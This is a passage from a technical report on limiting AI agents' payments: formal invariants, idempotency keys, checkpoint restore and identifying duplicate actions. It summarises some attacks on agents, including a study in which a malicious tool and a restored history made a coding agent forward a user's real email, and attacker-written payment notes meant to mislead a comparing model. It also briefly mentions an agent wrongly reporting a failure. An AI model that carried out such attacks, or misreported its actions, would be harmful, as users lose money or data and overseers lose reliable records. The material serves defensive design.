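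used(α, n) ≤ allowed(α, n)

The rule also covers the first attempt. Until the user approves α, allowed(α, n) is 0, so even one payment breaks the rule. If the message recording her approval arrives twice, allowed(α, n) stays at b because both messages refer to the same authorisation.

With a budget of one, the rule requires no arithmetic and becomes "every payment under α has an earlier approval of α and no earlier payment under α".

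The table compares all four rules. Authorisations A and B each allow one payment of $500 to Bob.

| Trace | Correct answer | Earlier approval | No payment since approval | Totals | Count per authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve A, pay A | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| pay A | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| approve A, pay A, pay A | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block | Block | Block |
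| approve A, approve B, pay A, pay B | Allow | Allow | Block (wrong) | Allow | Allow |
| approve A, pay A, approve A arrives again, pay A | Block | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| approve A, revoke A, approve B, pay B, pay B | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |

The simpler rules can be checked with just a bank statement and a list of approvals. The count per authorisation requires a way to link each payment to a click, which CapLease's ledger provides.

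### The same distinction in security protocols

Protocol researchers have long distinguished between having an earlier approval and having one's own approval. In 1997, Gavin Lowe published a hierarchy of authentication properties that includes non-injective and injective agreement. Agreement means that two parties who complete a protocol have the same values for certain data. Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) call agreement the most popular property in the hierarchy, although researchers have no general consensus on what authentication means.

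Tamarin's *Property Specification*, part of the manual for a program that proves properties of protocols, states both kinds of agreement as rules over traces. Applied to a payment, they use two kinds of entry. Running(user, bank, t) records that the user is taking part in an exchange with the bank about data t. Commit(bank, user, t) records that the bank has finished the exchange and believes that the user agreed to t. Apart from an exception for parties whose keys an attacker has obtained, the properties are:

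- **Non-injective agreement:** for every Commit(bank, user, t), there is an earlier Running(user, bank, t).
- **Injective agreement:** the same holds, and there is no other Commit on the same t.

If Running stands for the approval and Commit for the payment, non-injective agreement is the "earlier approval" rule, and injective agreement is the count per authorisation with b = 1. The manual explains that injective agreement is meant to prevent replay, and that this works only if t contains a fresh value. If t were just "$500 to Bob", the user could pay Bob $500 only once.

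The choice of fresh value determines which replays the property excludes. Suppose t contains the nonce of a payment token, and Running marks the issuer's creation of that token. In the double payment to Bob, the issuer creates two tokens and the bank accepts each once. This produces two Running entries and two Commit entries, with a different t for each token, so injective agreement holds. If t instead contains the identifier of the user's click, and Running marks the click, the second payment produces a second Commit with the same t, which violates injective agreement.

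A company could therefore correctly prove injective agreement for its payment protocol and still pay Bob twice. Anyone relying on such a proof should check what the Running entry stands for.

Tamarin's restrictions can also make a proof look stronger than it is. A restriction is a formula that excludes certain traces from the analysis. The manual includes one that allows an action only once for each value. Someone who writes "the bank pays once per approval" as a restriction has assumed the result instead of proving it. The assumption is reasonable if the real bank refuses repeated payments, but the proof provides no evidence that it does.

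### Further invariants

A limit on the number of payments doesn't stop an agent from paying the wrong person or paying a year late. Five more rules cover the other conditions a user would normally attach to an approval. In the formulas, pay(α, x) means the bank carries out action x under authorisation α.

- **Exact binding.** The bank carries out only the action that the user approved. If an entry is pay(α, x), then x = act(α), where act(α) is the approved action with all its details.
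- **Time limit.** An approval can't be used after a fixed period. If entry i is pay(α, x), then tᵢ − t(α) ≤ Δ, where tᵢ is the time of the payment, t(α) is the time of the approval, and Δ is the period, such as 24 hours.
- **No use after revocation.** If entry i is pay(α, x), then no entry j < i is revoke(α).
- **Spent authority stays spent.** Restoring a system to an earlier state doesn't give back used permission. If m ≤ n, then spent(α, m) ≤ spent(α, n), where spent(α, n) is the number of uses that the ledger shows after n entries.
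- **Cumulative spending limit.** The total of all payments stays within a limit L. For every n, the sum of amount(x) over all payments among the first n entries is at most L.

If a click's message arrives twice, t(α) should be the time of the first arrival. Otherwise, someone could keep an old approval valid by resending the message.

The rule about spent authority concerns the ledger, whereas the others concern payments. Zheng and colleagues set out two invariants for agents that return to a checkpoint: the restore doesn't repeat any irreversible effect, and used credentials stay used. The count per authorisation already covers the first, because a restore adds an entry to the trace but doesn't erase earlier ones. A monitor that gets its count from a ledger can apply that rule correctly only if the ledger is never rolled back, so the second invariant is also needed.

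The spending limit matters most when a user gives standing permission. If an agent may pay any invoice under $100, it could pay 40 invoices of $99 and spend $3,960 without breaking the rule for any single invoice. The limit doesn't replace counting uses, because with L set at $1,200, the agent could still pay Bob's $500 twice.

Some of these rules are safety properties that a monitor at the agent's runtime cannot fully enforce. Schneider points out that a monitor needs enough control to stop the events a rule forbids. If the user revokes her approval after the request has been sent, the monitor can no longer stop the bank from paying, so it can enforce only a weaker rule, "send no request after revocation". The time limit can have the same problem if a slow network delays the request.

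### Testing the set on short traces

Working through small traces is an easy way to find mistakes in a set of rules before anyone builds a monitor. In the table, A, B and C are authorisations that each allow one payment of $500 to Bob. The time limit is 24 hours and the spending limit is $1,200. Unless the trace includes a wait, everything happens on the same day.

| Trace | Rule broken | When |
|---|---|---|
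| Approve A; pay Bob $500 under A | None | |
| Approve A; pay Bob $500 under A; pay Bob $500 under A | Budget | Second payment |
| Approve A; pay Eve $500 under A | Exact binding | The payment |
| Approve A; pay Bob $250 under A; pay Bob $250 under A | Exact binding | First payment |
| Approve A; wait 25 hours; pay Bob $500 under A | Time limit | The payment |
| Approve A; revoke A; pay Bob $500 under A | Revocation | The payment |
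| Approve A; pay Bob $500 under A; restore the ledger to its state before the payment | Spent authority stays spent | The restore |
| Approve A, B and C; pay Bob $500 under each | Spending limit | Third payment |
| Approve A; do nothing | None | |
| Approve A; pay Bob $500 under A; approve B after the agent wrongly reports a failure; pay Bob $500 under B | None | |

Each of the six rules catches at least one trace that the other five allow, so none of them is redundant.

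The restored ledger breaks a rule before the agent does any further harm. Bob has received only $500 at that point, so the budget rule still holds. A monitor that detected the restore could stop payments until someone compared the ledger with the bank's records.

In the trace with two payments of $250, the total matches what the user approved, but exact binding blocks the first payment because she approved one transfer of $500. Someone who doesn't mind how the agent divides the money could replace exact binding and the budget with a $500 spending limit for that authorisation. The agent could then make several transfers, and a retry after a full payment would still fail.

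### Proving that Bob gets at most one payment

Lamport's method for proving that a condition always holds uses induction. One shows that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps, in any order. Lamport credits the idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft.

The method works on a small model of one authorisation with b = 1. The model has two variables. The status, s, is *new*, *open* or *spent*, and p is the number of payments that the bank has made under the authorisation. At the start, s is *new* and p is 0. Three kinds of step are possible:

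| Step | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | s is *new* | s becomes *open* |
| Pay | s is *open* | s becomes *spent* and p increases by 1, in one indivisible step |
| Any other event, such as a timeout, a new token, a restored agent or a repeated approval message | Always | s and p stay the same |

The aim is to prove that p ≤ 1 at all times. Assuming only that p ≤ 1 before a Pay step is not enough, because p might already be 1 while s is *open*, and the step would then raise p to 2. This combination never occurs, but the condition p ≤ 1 doesn't rule it out.

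The solution is to prove a stronger condition that connects the two variables:

J: p = 1 if s is *spent*, and p = 0 otherwise

1. At the start, s is *new* and p is 0, so J holds.
2. An Approve step changes s from *new* to *open*. By J, p was 0 before the step, and it stays 0, so J still holds.
3. A Pay step can happen only when s is *open*. By J, p was 0. Afterwards, s is *spent* and p is 1, so J still holds.
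4. Any other event changes neither variable, so J still holds.

J therefore holds after every step. J allows p to be only 0 or 1, so the bank never makes a second payment under this authorisation.

The proof applies to any number of retries, tokens and workers, because they can change s or p only through a Pay step. It also makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour. *Theory a0n_agree*, a file in an online collection of machine-checked proofs, similarly states non-injective agreement as an invariant of a small state machine with running, commit and corruption steps.

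The cases also show which changes to the system would invalidate the proof. If someone adds a step that restores the ledger, s can go from *spent* back to *open* while p stays at 1. J then fails, and a second Pay step becomes possible.

Treating Pay as one indivisible step is a simplification. CapLease has to split the step, so its limit on effects also depends on the bank recognising repeated keys.

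### When the check and the update are separate steps

A less careful program might first read the status and then, in a later step, mark the authorisation as spent and pay. Two workers sharing the authorisation can then take their steps in this order:

| Step | Status afterwards | Payments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | *open* | 0 |
| Worker 1 reads the status and finds *open* | *open* | 0 |
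| Worker 2 reads the status and finds *open* | *open* | 0 |
| Worker 1 marks the authorisation as spent and pays | *spent* | 1 |
| Worker 2 marks the authorisation as spent and pays | *spent* | 2 |

Two workers with two steps each can run those steps in six orders, four of which produce a double payment. The other two are safe because one worker finishes before the other starts. If only a few milliseconds separate reading from paying, nearly every test run will use a safe order, and the program will seem correct.

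Induction finds the error without trying the different orders of steps. The case for the Pay step relied on s being *open*. It was open when Worker 2 read the status, but Worker 1 changed it before Worker 2 acted. Lamport's method checks for this separately, by requiring a proof that each process preserves its own conditions and then a proof that no step by another process can make those conditions false.

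Lamport's own example is correct even though it has a gap between check and update. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The producer checks for room and adds its message in separate steps. Lamport assumes only that reading or setting one of the program's shared counters is indivisible. This is enough because there is only one producer. Between the producer's two steps, the consumer can only remove messages, so any room the producer found is still there. Two workers sharing one approval are more like two producers competing for the last place in the buffer.

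The same reasoning shows which of the six rules need an atomic check. After a check passes, another worker can use up the budget or the spending limit, the user can revoke the approval, or the time limit can run out. For these rules, the system has to check and record the use in one step, as CapLease does with a compare-and-swap. The program can check exact binding in advance if the approved details and the request can't change, because a match will then remain a match.

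### What these rules cannot express

All six invariants only limit what the agent does, so they can't make it pay Bob. The requirement that an approved payment eventually happens is a liveness property, so no collection of halting monitors can guarantee it. In a similar example Schneider gives from electronic commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

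Adding a deadline doesn't let a monitor guarantee payment. "Bob gets $500 within 24 hours of approval" is formally a safety property, since a trace violates it once 24 hours pass without payment. But a monitor can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a limit measured in the program's own steps is enforceable. If the agent had to pay within ten steps, the monitor could halt it before the eleventh. The trace would then satisfy the rule even though Bob hadn't been paid.

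Some requirements concern more than one trace. A user might want an agent's messages to strangers to reveal nothing about her private files. One trace isn't enough to check this, because the agent might have written the same message whatever the files contained. One would have to compare the message with what the agent would have written if the files had been different. Information-flow policies are therefore not properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and a monitor can only enforce a stricter substitute. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids all messages after the program has read a file, which also blocks many harmless messages.

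The trace also doesn't show what the user meant. An approval entry records that the user clicked and perhaps what was on the screen. It looks the same whether Bob's invoice was genuine or forged, and whether she read the amount or clicked out of habit.

The words in a rule also need to cover everything the user cares about. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, even those deep in the system. For a payment agent, "pay" might have to include bank transfers, card payments, gift cards and changes to a standing order. If the definition covers only bank transfers, a proof that Bob gets at most one payment remains valid even when the agent pays him again by card.

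## When two calls count as the same action

A rule that allows one payment per approval works only if the system recognises a second attempt at the same payment. Every approach to preventing repeats depends on this. A nonce check stops a repeat only if the issuer gives both attempts the same nonce. A ledger has to match each request to an existing record, and a monitor has to identify which authorisation a payment uses up.

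If the test for sameness is too narrow, a reworded repeat counts as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. A test that is too broad blocks a second payment that the user wanted, because it looks like a repeat.

### Why the text of a call is not enough

Suppose the agent has already sent "$500 to Bob, reference A17". It might send any of these calls next:

| Next call | Same action? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
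| $500 to Bob, reference F92 | Usually | The model may make up a new reference for each attempt |
| $500 to Bob's account number | Yes, if the account is his | The name and the number identify one recipient |
| $500 to Eve | No | The user approved a payment to Bob |
| $500 to Bob, a month later | Usually not | It is probably for the next month's work |
| $500 to Bob, five minutes later | Unclear | It could be a retry or a second invoice |

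The same field can be irrelevant in one system and essential in another. A system should ignore any change in the reference if the model makes it up, but if the reference is Bob's invoice number, a change means a different payment.

Two calls with identical text can also have different effects. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the coding agent Cline using a simulated mail service, in which a new forwarding rule applied to whichever mailbox was active. The agent created a rule for a disposable test mailbox, then switched to the user's real mailbox for a read-only check. A malicious tool caused a failure, and the user restored the agent's task history to before it created the rule. The agent sent the same call again, but the real mailbox was still active, so the service began forwarding the user's real email.

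### A hand-written form for each tool

Xu and colleagues want someone who understands a tool to decide in advance which differences matter. That person writes a program that converts each call into a canonical action, a standard form in which calls with the same effect look the same. For a bank transfer, the program might do the following:

1. Replace "Bob" with the account number from the user's address book.
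2. Write the amount in one format, so that "$500" and "500.00 USD" match.
3. Remove the reference if the model made it up.
4. Add the user's identity and the account that the money comes from.
5. Hash the result.

If the address book contains two Bobs, the program can't tell which one to pay. CapLease refuses the call, because a wrong guess could either pay Bob twice or block a payment to the other Bob. CapLease's action identity also includes the target resource, so a form for the mail service could look up the active mailbox and tell the two identical calls apart.

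Normalising the format of a model's proposed calls doesn't remove all the variation between them. Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, collected 96 responses from two models to 24 test cases and normalised the proposed calls. If the models had always proposed the same action for the same case, there would have been at most 24 different proposals, but there were 42. Some of the differences may have been real disagreements about what to do, so a form that merged them all could have treated different actions as the same.

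Xu and colleagues tested CapLease's forms on pairs of calls that they had not used to develop the forms. The test covered 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. They counted an evasion when equivalent calls received different identities, and a collision when calls with different effects received the same one. Writing a form for each tool reduced evasions from 45 pairs (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%), with no observed collisions.

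This is the best evidence for any of the methods in this section, but it has limits. With no collisions in 324 pairs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. The main text doesn't identify the simpler method that produced the 13.9%, so the remaining 0.9% is more informative than the size of the drop. It also doesn't report how many calls the forms refused as ambiguous, which matters because a form that refused every call would have no evasions or collisions.

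In CapLease, a reworded call that gets a different identity doesn't necessarily lead to a double payment. The issuer also checks that the user's click covers the requested action. The click doesn't cover the reworded call, so the issuer should refuse it. The remaining danger is that the user approves the payment again.

### Choosing fields and a time window

A simpler kind of form lists the fields that identify an action and sets a period during which a match counts as a repeat. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software in which each tool declares its identifying fields and the caller computes an idempotency key from them. If the same key arrives again within the set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns its earlier result without acting again.

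If the amount and recipient are the identifying fields, this rule correctly allows another $500 payment to Bob a month later. But it also blocks payment of a second $500 invoice from Bob on the same day, and it allows a repeat payment if the agent crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday. A longer period would catch Monday's repeat but block more intended payments.

Suppose 10,000 payments include six accidental repeats, all made within 24 hours of the original, and 50 wanted second payments of the same amount to the same person on the same day. A rule that blocks any second payment of the same amount to the same person within 24 hours stops all six repeats but also blocks the 50 wanted payments. Accidental repeats may be so rare that a broad rule mostly blocks payments people want.

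The key that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use includes a fixed time interval. If each interval is an hour long and starts on the hour, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 have different keys, so the retry counts as a new action. Two separate requests at 10:05 and 10:45 have the same key if their other details match, so the second counts as a repeat of the first.

Repeats are harder to detect in free text than in payments. A payment usually has an amount and an account that identify it, but an email may have no equivalent. If the system compares whole emails, it treats a reworded repeat as a new action. If it compares only the recipient and subject, it may block a second email that says something new.

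### The work of writing the forms

Someone has to write a form for each tool and update it when the tool changes. A company can limit this work by first identifying the tools whose effects nobody can undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that developers label each tool as a pure calculation, a read, a correctable change or a destructive change, and declare whether repeating a call is harmless and which resources the tool reads and writes. The paper describes this as little work compared with writing programs to judge an agent's behaviour.

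These declarations would show that a transfer needs protection, but not that "Bob" and his account number refer to the same person. Matching the two still requires a form written for the tool.

Tool descriptions also need protection from tampering. Xu and colleagues took 74 tools from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and put each in a wrapper with a generic name. Methods that judged a tool by its name or description accepted all 27 high-risk tools. A method that relied on authenticated descriptions rejected all 27 and still accepted the 47 harmless tools. With this method, an attacker can't disguise a tool just by renaming it, as long as the authenticated description is correct.

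### A model that compares calls with a log

Zheng and colleagues designed ACRFence to avoid writing a form for every tool. It uses a second language model to compare new calls with a record of what the agent has already done. It is meant for agents that return to a checkpoint.

A program between the agent and its tools keeps a log that survives the restore. For each irreversible call, the log includes the tool, the arguments, the result, any credential the agent used and the branch of the conversation that the call came from. When a restored agent proposes a call, ACRFence responds in one of three ways:

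- **The call has the same intent as an earlier one.** ACRFence returns the recorded result and doesn't contact the bank. This would apply to the $500 payment to Bob with a new reference number.
- **The call differs in an important detail, such as the recipient.** ACRFence blocks it, displays the earlier effects and requires an explicit fork, meaning a deliberate decision to start a separate branch.
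- **The call uses a spent credential.** ACRFence warns the agent before the request reaches the service.

The comparison runs only after a restore, so it wouldn't slow down ordinary calls. A language model might also match "October invoice" with "invoice for October" without anyone having written a rule for payment notes.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the attacks that ACRFence is meant to stop, but they had not implemented or evaluated ACRFence itself, so its rates of evasion and collision are unknown. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls, that the important fields aren't always obvious, and that an attacker who knows how the comparison works could write ambiguous arguments.

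For example, Bob could ask for the payment note to read "second instalment, separate from the first". If the restored agent copies it into a new request, the comparing model has to decide whether to believe text that Bob wrote. Even harmless wording might affect the decision. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, changing the label on an invalid key made one model choose the correct key much less often.

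Returning a recorded result also makes a mistaken match hard to notice. Suppose the user wants a second payment and ACRFence classifies it as a repeat. The agent receives the success message from the first payment and tells her that it has paid Bob again, although no more money has moved. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. Refusing the call would be less convenient after a real retry, but the agent would know that the second payment hadn't gone through.

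### Recording the call before sending it

The runtime doesn't need to compare calls if a retry reuses the original one. It can save the model's call before sending it and, after a failure, send the saved copy without querying the model again. Two requests then count as the same action if they come from the same saved step, regardless of their text.

Durable execution engines work in a similar way. These programs help other software continue after a crash. As *LogAct* (2026) describes two of them, Temporal and Restate, they record the results of operations that might turn out differently next time, and supply the recorded results when the software recovers. In an agent, the model's output is one such result, so the payment to Bob could work like this:

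1. The model proposes "$500 to Bob, reference A17".
2. The engine saves the complete call.
3. The engine sends it to the bank and then crashes.
4. After restarting, the engine finds the saved call and sends it again, still with reference A17.

The bank must still recognise the reference. *L3M* (2026), which describes a log-based agent runtime, notes that a crash after an action but before its result is recorded can leave a call that the service must reconcile or retry safely.

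Saving only the reference may not be enough. Li's simulated billing service, which follows Stripe's conventions, rejects a repeated key if the other details have changed. If the model reworded the payment note when retrying, the service would reject the request, and the agent might still not know whether it had paid. Resending the complete saved call avoids this problem.

Song Xu's experiments support this approach for crashes and repeated requests. The full system gave each action an identifier, kept a lasting record of it and used a simulated service that recognised repeated keys. It produced no repeated effects in 200 trials, while each of three simpler systems produced 117. However, Song Xu collected all the model responses before the trials and reused them, so no model could change its plan after a failure.

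Agent frameworks don't always use the results they have saved. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks without calling a language model in the main experiments. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused saved results when a task resumed after a pause, but repeated work it had already recorded after Khan killed the process. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had external effects, although its documentation says it resumes without repeating them.

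### Why recorded calls do not cover a new plan

Durable execution engines rely on a programmer to lay out the possible steps in advance. *LogAct* points out that an agent's steps aren't laid out this way, because the model chooses each one based on everything that has happened so far. Similarly, *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that the formal proof for Durable Functions, Microsoft's durable execution engine, covers replay only for deterministic programs, which always take the same steps when given the same recorded results.

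If a crash interrupts the payment to Bob, the engine can return to the saved step. But if the bank's reply times out and the timeout message enters the model's context, the model may propose another transfer or a card payment. The engine saves this proposal as a new step and sends it, with no record that it is another attempt at the original payment.

Deliberately returning an agent to a checkpoint creates the same problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores everything before the checkpoint from its log, so the earlier effects don't happen again. It then makes a new call to the model at the checkpoint, because someone who rewinds an agent usually wants it to do something different, and replaying the old responses would produce the same outcome.

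A payment made after the checkpoint therefore loses its link to the agent's next proposal. In the frameworks they reviewed, Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism that ties the outcome of a new model call to decisions made before the restore. An approval for one plan may remain usable after the model chooses another. Each restore also gives an attacker another chance to get a favourable choice from the model.

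### How the methods compare

| | Hand-written form | Model comparing with a log | Recorded call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a repeat when | The form's author did not foresee a variation | The model treats a reworded call as new | The agent replans or someone rewinds it |
| Blocks a wanted action when | The form omits a detail that matters, or the call is ambiguous | The model treats a new request as old | Rarely, because it only matches attempts at one saved step |
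| Work for each tool | Writing and maintaining a form | Little | Little, but the service must recognise repeats |
| Main risk of manipulation | Someone changes or wrongly writes the tool's description | Someone writes misleading text into the call | A service returns an error that prompts a new plan |
| Evidence | Three evasions and no collisions in 648 pairs | No evaluation | No repeats in 200 trials with fixed model responses |

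The two experiments measure different things, so their figures don't show which method is better. The recorded-call trials didn't test whether a program could recognise a reworded payment, and the test of hand-written forms didn't involve crashing an agent.

A payment system has good reason to combine these methods. After a crash, it can resend the saved call, which requires no judgement about meaning. When the model proposes a new call, it can use a hand-written form to compare that call with earlier ones. A model that compares calls could help with free text, but letting it hold a call for review would be safer than letting it approve a second payment.

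The right balance also depends on the action. A payment system should usually hold a call that might be a duplicate. A system that sends fire alerts for a data centre should let such a call through, because a second alert is a small nuisance and a blocked one could be disastrous.

### When only the user can decide

Li recommends that the runtime keep one key for each intent and replace any new key that the model supplies on a retry. But the runtime still has to detect when a new intent begins, which may not be possible from the call alone.

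Khan proves a closely related limit for agents that pause for approval. Suppose the user has approved an action, the agent has carried it out, and the same approval arrives again. The network may have delivered a duplicate, in which case the agent should do nothing, or the user may have deliberately gone back to run the action again. If the messages and the program's records are identical in both cases, the program can't distinguish them, so any fixed response will be wrong in one of them. A program that chooses at random will still be wrong at least half the time in at least one case.

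The solution is to include a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new request, such as a separate number for each decision. Khan's proof doesn't apply when messages carry such a marker, and even an ordinary request number can serve as one. With agents, the marker also has to come from a reliable source, because a model that makes up a new reference for a retry marks an old payment as a new one.

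LangGraph made two opposite mistakes in Khan's tests. When someone returned to an approval and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the new answer but continued with the old one. When several processes answered the same pending approval at once, LangGraph ran the action once for each process in 36 of 40 test configurations.

If an agent requests two $500 payments to Bob five minutes apart, the most reliable sign that the second is a separate payment is a new confirmation from the user, as in CapLease. The confirmation screen should show the earlier payment and whether the bank has confirmed it. If it shows only "Pay Bob $500?", the user may think she is approving the original payment again.

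Asking the user about every call would soon annoy her, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading. The system could ask only when a new call matches an earlier one and nothing else distinguishes them. If the user plans to be away, she can distinguish the calls in advance by approving invoices 1041 and 1042 separately. The invoice numbers should come from her or her accounting records, because Bob could send the same bill under two numbers.

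## What can be promised when the outcome of an action is unknown

Suppose the system recognises the agent's second request as a retry of the original payment to Bob. It still has to decide whether to send the request when the bank may already have paid.

Programmers met this problem as soon as programs began to call each other over networks. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) described a system at Xerox that let a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if the procedure were local. The calling computer gave each call an identifier and resent the call until it got an answer. The receiving computer kept the identifier of the latest call from each caller and discarded duplicates. If a call returned a result, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call ended in an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the caller couldn't tell which.

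The Xerox system avoided some of this uncertainty by distinguishing a slow computer from an unreachable one. The caller sent regular probes and kept waiting as long as the other computer answered them. An agent's runtime that gives up after 30 seconds, even if the bank is still processing the payment, creates uncertainty that a longer wait might have avoided. Probes don't help if the bank's computer crashes, because it may have crashed before or after making the payment.

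### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A system can make one of three promises about an action's effects. "At most once" means that Bob gets one payment or none. "At least once" means that he gets one or more. "Exactly once" combines the two. The table shows what Bob receives after a timeout, depending on what went wrong and what the caller does:

| What the caller does | The first request never arrived | The bank paid, but its reply went missing |
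|---|---|---|
| Never retries (at most once) | $0 | $500 |
| Retries until it gets a reply (at least once) | $500 | $1,000 or more |
| What the user wants (exactly once) | $500 | $500 |

No rule the caller follows alone can produce the last row, because the caller sees the same timeout in both columns and has to act the same way in both. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the caller retries with probability p, Bob gets a second payment with probability p in one case and no payment with probability 1 − p in the other, so reducing one risk increases the other by the same amount.

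A caller that has to guess can at least compare the costs. Let q be the probability that the bank has already paid, D the average cost of a duplicate and M the cost of a missed payment. Retrying costs qD on average and stopping costs (1 − q)M, so retrying is cheaper when

q < M / (M + D)

If Bob returns duplicate payments four times out of five, a second $500 payment costs the user $100 on average. If a missed payment costs her a $25 late fee, the caller should retry only when q, the probability that the first payment went through, is below 25/125, or 20%. The threshold is much higher for a reminder to a colleague, because a second copy does almost no harm. Following the threshold reduces the average loss, but it doesn't enforce the rule that one approval leads to at most one payment.

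### Why the ledger and the bank can disagree

The runtime would avoid the problem if it could make and record the payment in one transaction, as USDC's program does on a blockchain. But the authorisation ledger and the bank's accounts are in separate databases, usually at separate companies, and Xu and colleagues note that the two generally can't share a transaction.

One of them therefore has to change first, and a crash between the two changes leaves them in disagreement.

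Researchers who study crash recovery call a closely related difficulty the output commit problem. A program can return to an earlier state, but it can't take back a message it has sent to the outside world. So before it sends such a message, it has to save enough information to ensure that it never returns to a state in which it hadn't sent the message. Zheng and colleagues describe the effects that remain after an agent is restored as a case of this problem.

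Saving the request before sending it solves only part of the problem. After a crash, the runtime has no record of whether it sent the saved request or whether the bank acted on it. It needs the bank's help to find out, because only the bank has that information.

### How an idempotency key resolves the uncertainty

An idempotency key lets the runtime repeat a request without first finding out what happened. Many companies support such keys, and Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, proposed a common standard through the Internet Engineering Task Force. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* and Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describe how keys work at a large payment company. The table compares the proposal with version 1 of Stripe's interface:

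| What the service receives | Proposed standard | Stripe, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | Process the request | Processes it and saves the response |
| The same key and details, after the first request has finished | Return the earlier result | Returns the saved response, even if it was an error |
| The same key while the first request is still running | Return a conflict error | Returns a conflict error; the client should wait and retry with the same key |
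| The same key with different details | Return an error | Returns an error |
| The same key after it has expired | Depends on the service's published policy | Treats the request as new once it has deleted the key |

If the bank's reply is lost, retrying with the same key therefore leaves Bob with $500 whether or not the bank had already paid, and the runtime receives the result.

The conflict error also reveals a first request that is still running, which an agent would miss if it only checked the list of payments.

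An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate action without showing whether the first attempt succeeded. If Stripe's server fails during a payment, it may return a 500 (internal server) error. Stripe tells clients to treat the outcome as unknown, because the payment may have gone through. Retrying with the same key returns the saved error for as long as Stripe keeps it, so the client has to look up the payment or wait for a notification from Stripe to learn the outcome. In version 2 of the API, a retry instead makes Stripe try to complete the failed work, where possible, and return an updated response.

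If the service refuses a retry because the model reworded the payment note, retrying with a new key would avoid the error but could pay Bob twice. Stripe tells clients to use a new key for a corrected request only after confirming that the original didn't succeed and isn't still running.

### When the key expires before the agent returns

Services keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024) gives 24 hours by default but only 120 seconds in its test environment, so a late retry will behave differently in testing than in production. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 and uses a 30-day window in version 2. A key expires after 48 hours under Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests*, and a client may then reuse it for a different request.

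Birrell and Nelson's system could discard its records after about five minutes, because by then no copy of a call was likely to be still in transit. An agent may resume much later than that. If it pays Bob on Friday evening, crashes before the reply arrives and restarts on Monday, its runtime will resend the request with the same key, and a service that has deleted the key will pay Bob again.

Key expiry weakens CapLease's guarantee in practice. The proof assumes that the service applies each key only once, with no time limit, and CapLease keeps an unresolved slot for as long as necessary. To close this gap, the ledger should record when the runtime first sent the request, and automatic retries should stop before the key can expire. Stripe similarly advises that if the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, the client should not retry with either the old key or a new one. The client should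 instead check Stripe's records and contact support if they don't show the outcome.

A service could also make late retries fail safely. Jena and Dalal allow services to require keys that contain a time. A service could then refuse any key older than its oldest record, because it could no longer check whether it had already received that key. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski used roughly synchronised clocks in a message protocol that detects duplicates even when the recipient has no stored record of the sender. In Bob's case, the bank would refuse Monday's request instead of paying again, but the runtime would still need to find out what happened on Friday.

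### Which of these rules bind anyone

Technical standards use "must" for a requirement and "should" for advice that a developer may ignore for a good reason. In Jena and Dalal's proposal, a client must not use one key for requests with different contents, and a service must publish its rules on keys. Almost everything that protects Bob is a "should", including returning the earlier result and refusing a second request while the first is running. Jena and Dalal also warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar service will respect the key.

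The proposal is not currently binding. It was a working document that expired in April 2026. It lists 19 companies and projects that already have a similar feature, but they name the key differently and sometimes put it in different places. Stripe's documentation matters more in practice to a developer who uses Stripe, because it describes what that service does.

Agents often reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP tool can carry a label called idempotentHint, which means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The label is false by default and guarantees nothing, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tools*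 (2026) makes labels optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even an accurate label covers only identical arguments, so it doesn't establish that a request is safe to repeat once the model has reworded it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a binding rule on broken connections that can cause duplicate payments. MCP removed the feature that let a client resume a reply after the connection broke (*Key Changes*, 2026). The client must now send a new request with a new request ID. The server must treat the closed connection as a cancellation, but MCP says only that it should stop work "as soon as practical", and by then the bank may have paid. A client that follows the rule literally repeats a payment whose outcome it doesn't know, under an ID that the server can't match to the original.

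A payment tool can avoid this by accepting an idempotency key as an ordinary argument. The runtime would then send the same key even though the request ID had changed.

### When the service ignores the key

When Xu and colleagues tested CapLease with a service that ignored repeated keys, the numbers of issued and admitted uses stayed within the budget even though the service produced duplicate effects. In Bob's case, the failure would happen like this:

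1. The ledger marks the slot as Prepared, and the runtime sends the payment with key k.
2. The bank pays Bob, and the runtime crashes before it records the receipt.
3. The runtime restarts, finds the Prepared slot and resends the request with k.
4. The bank ignores k and pays Bob again.

The ledger has issued one slot and admitted one use, but two payments were made. An auditor who checked only the ledger would find nothing wrong.

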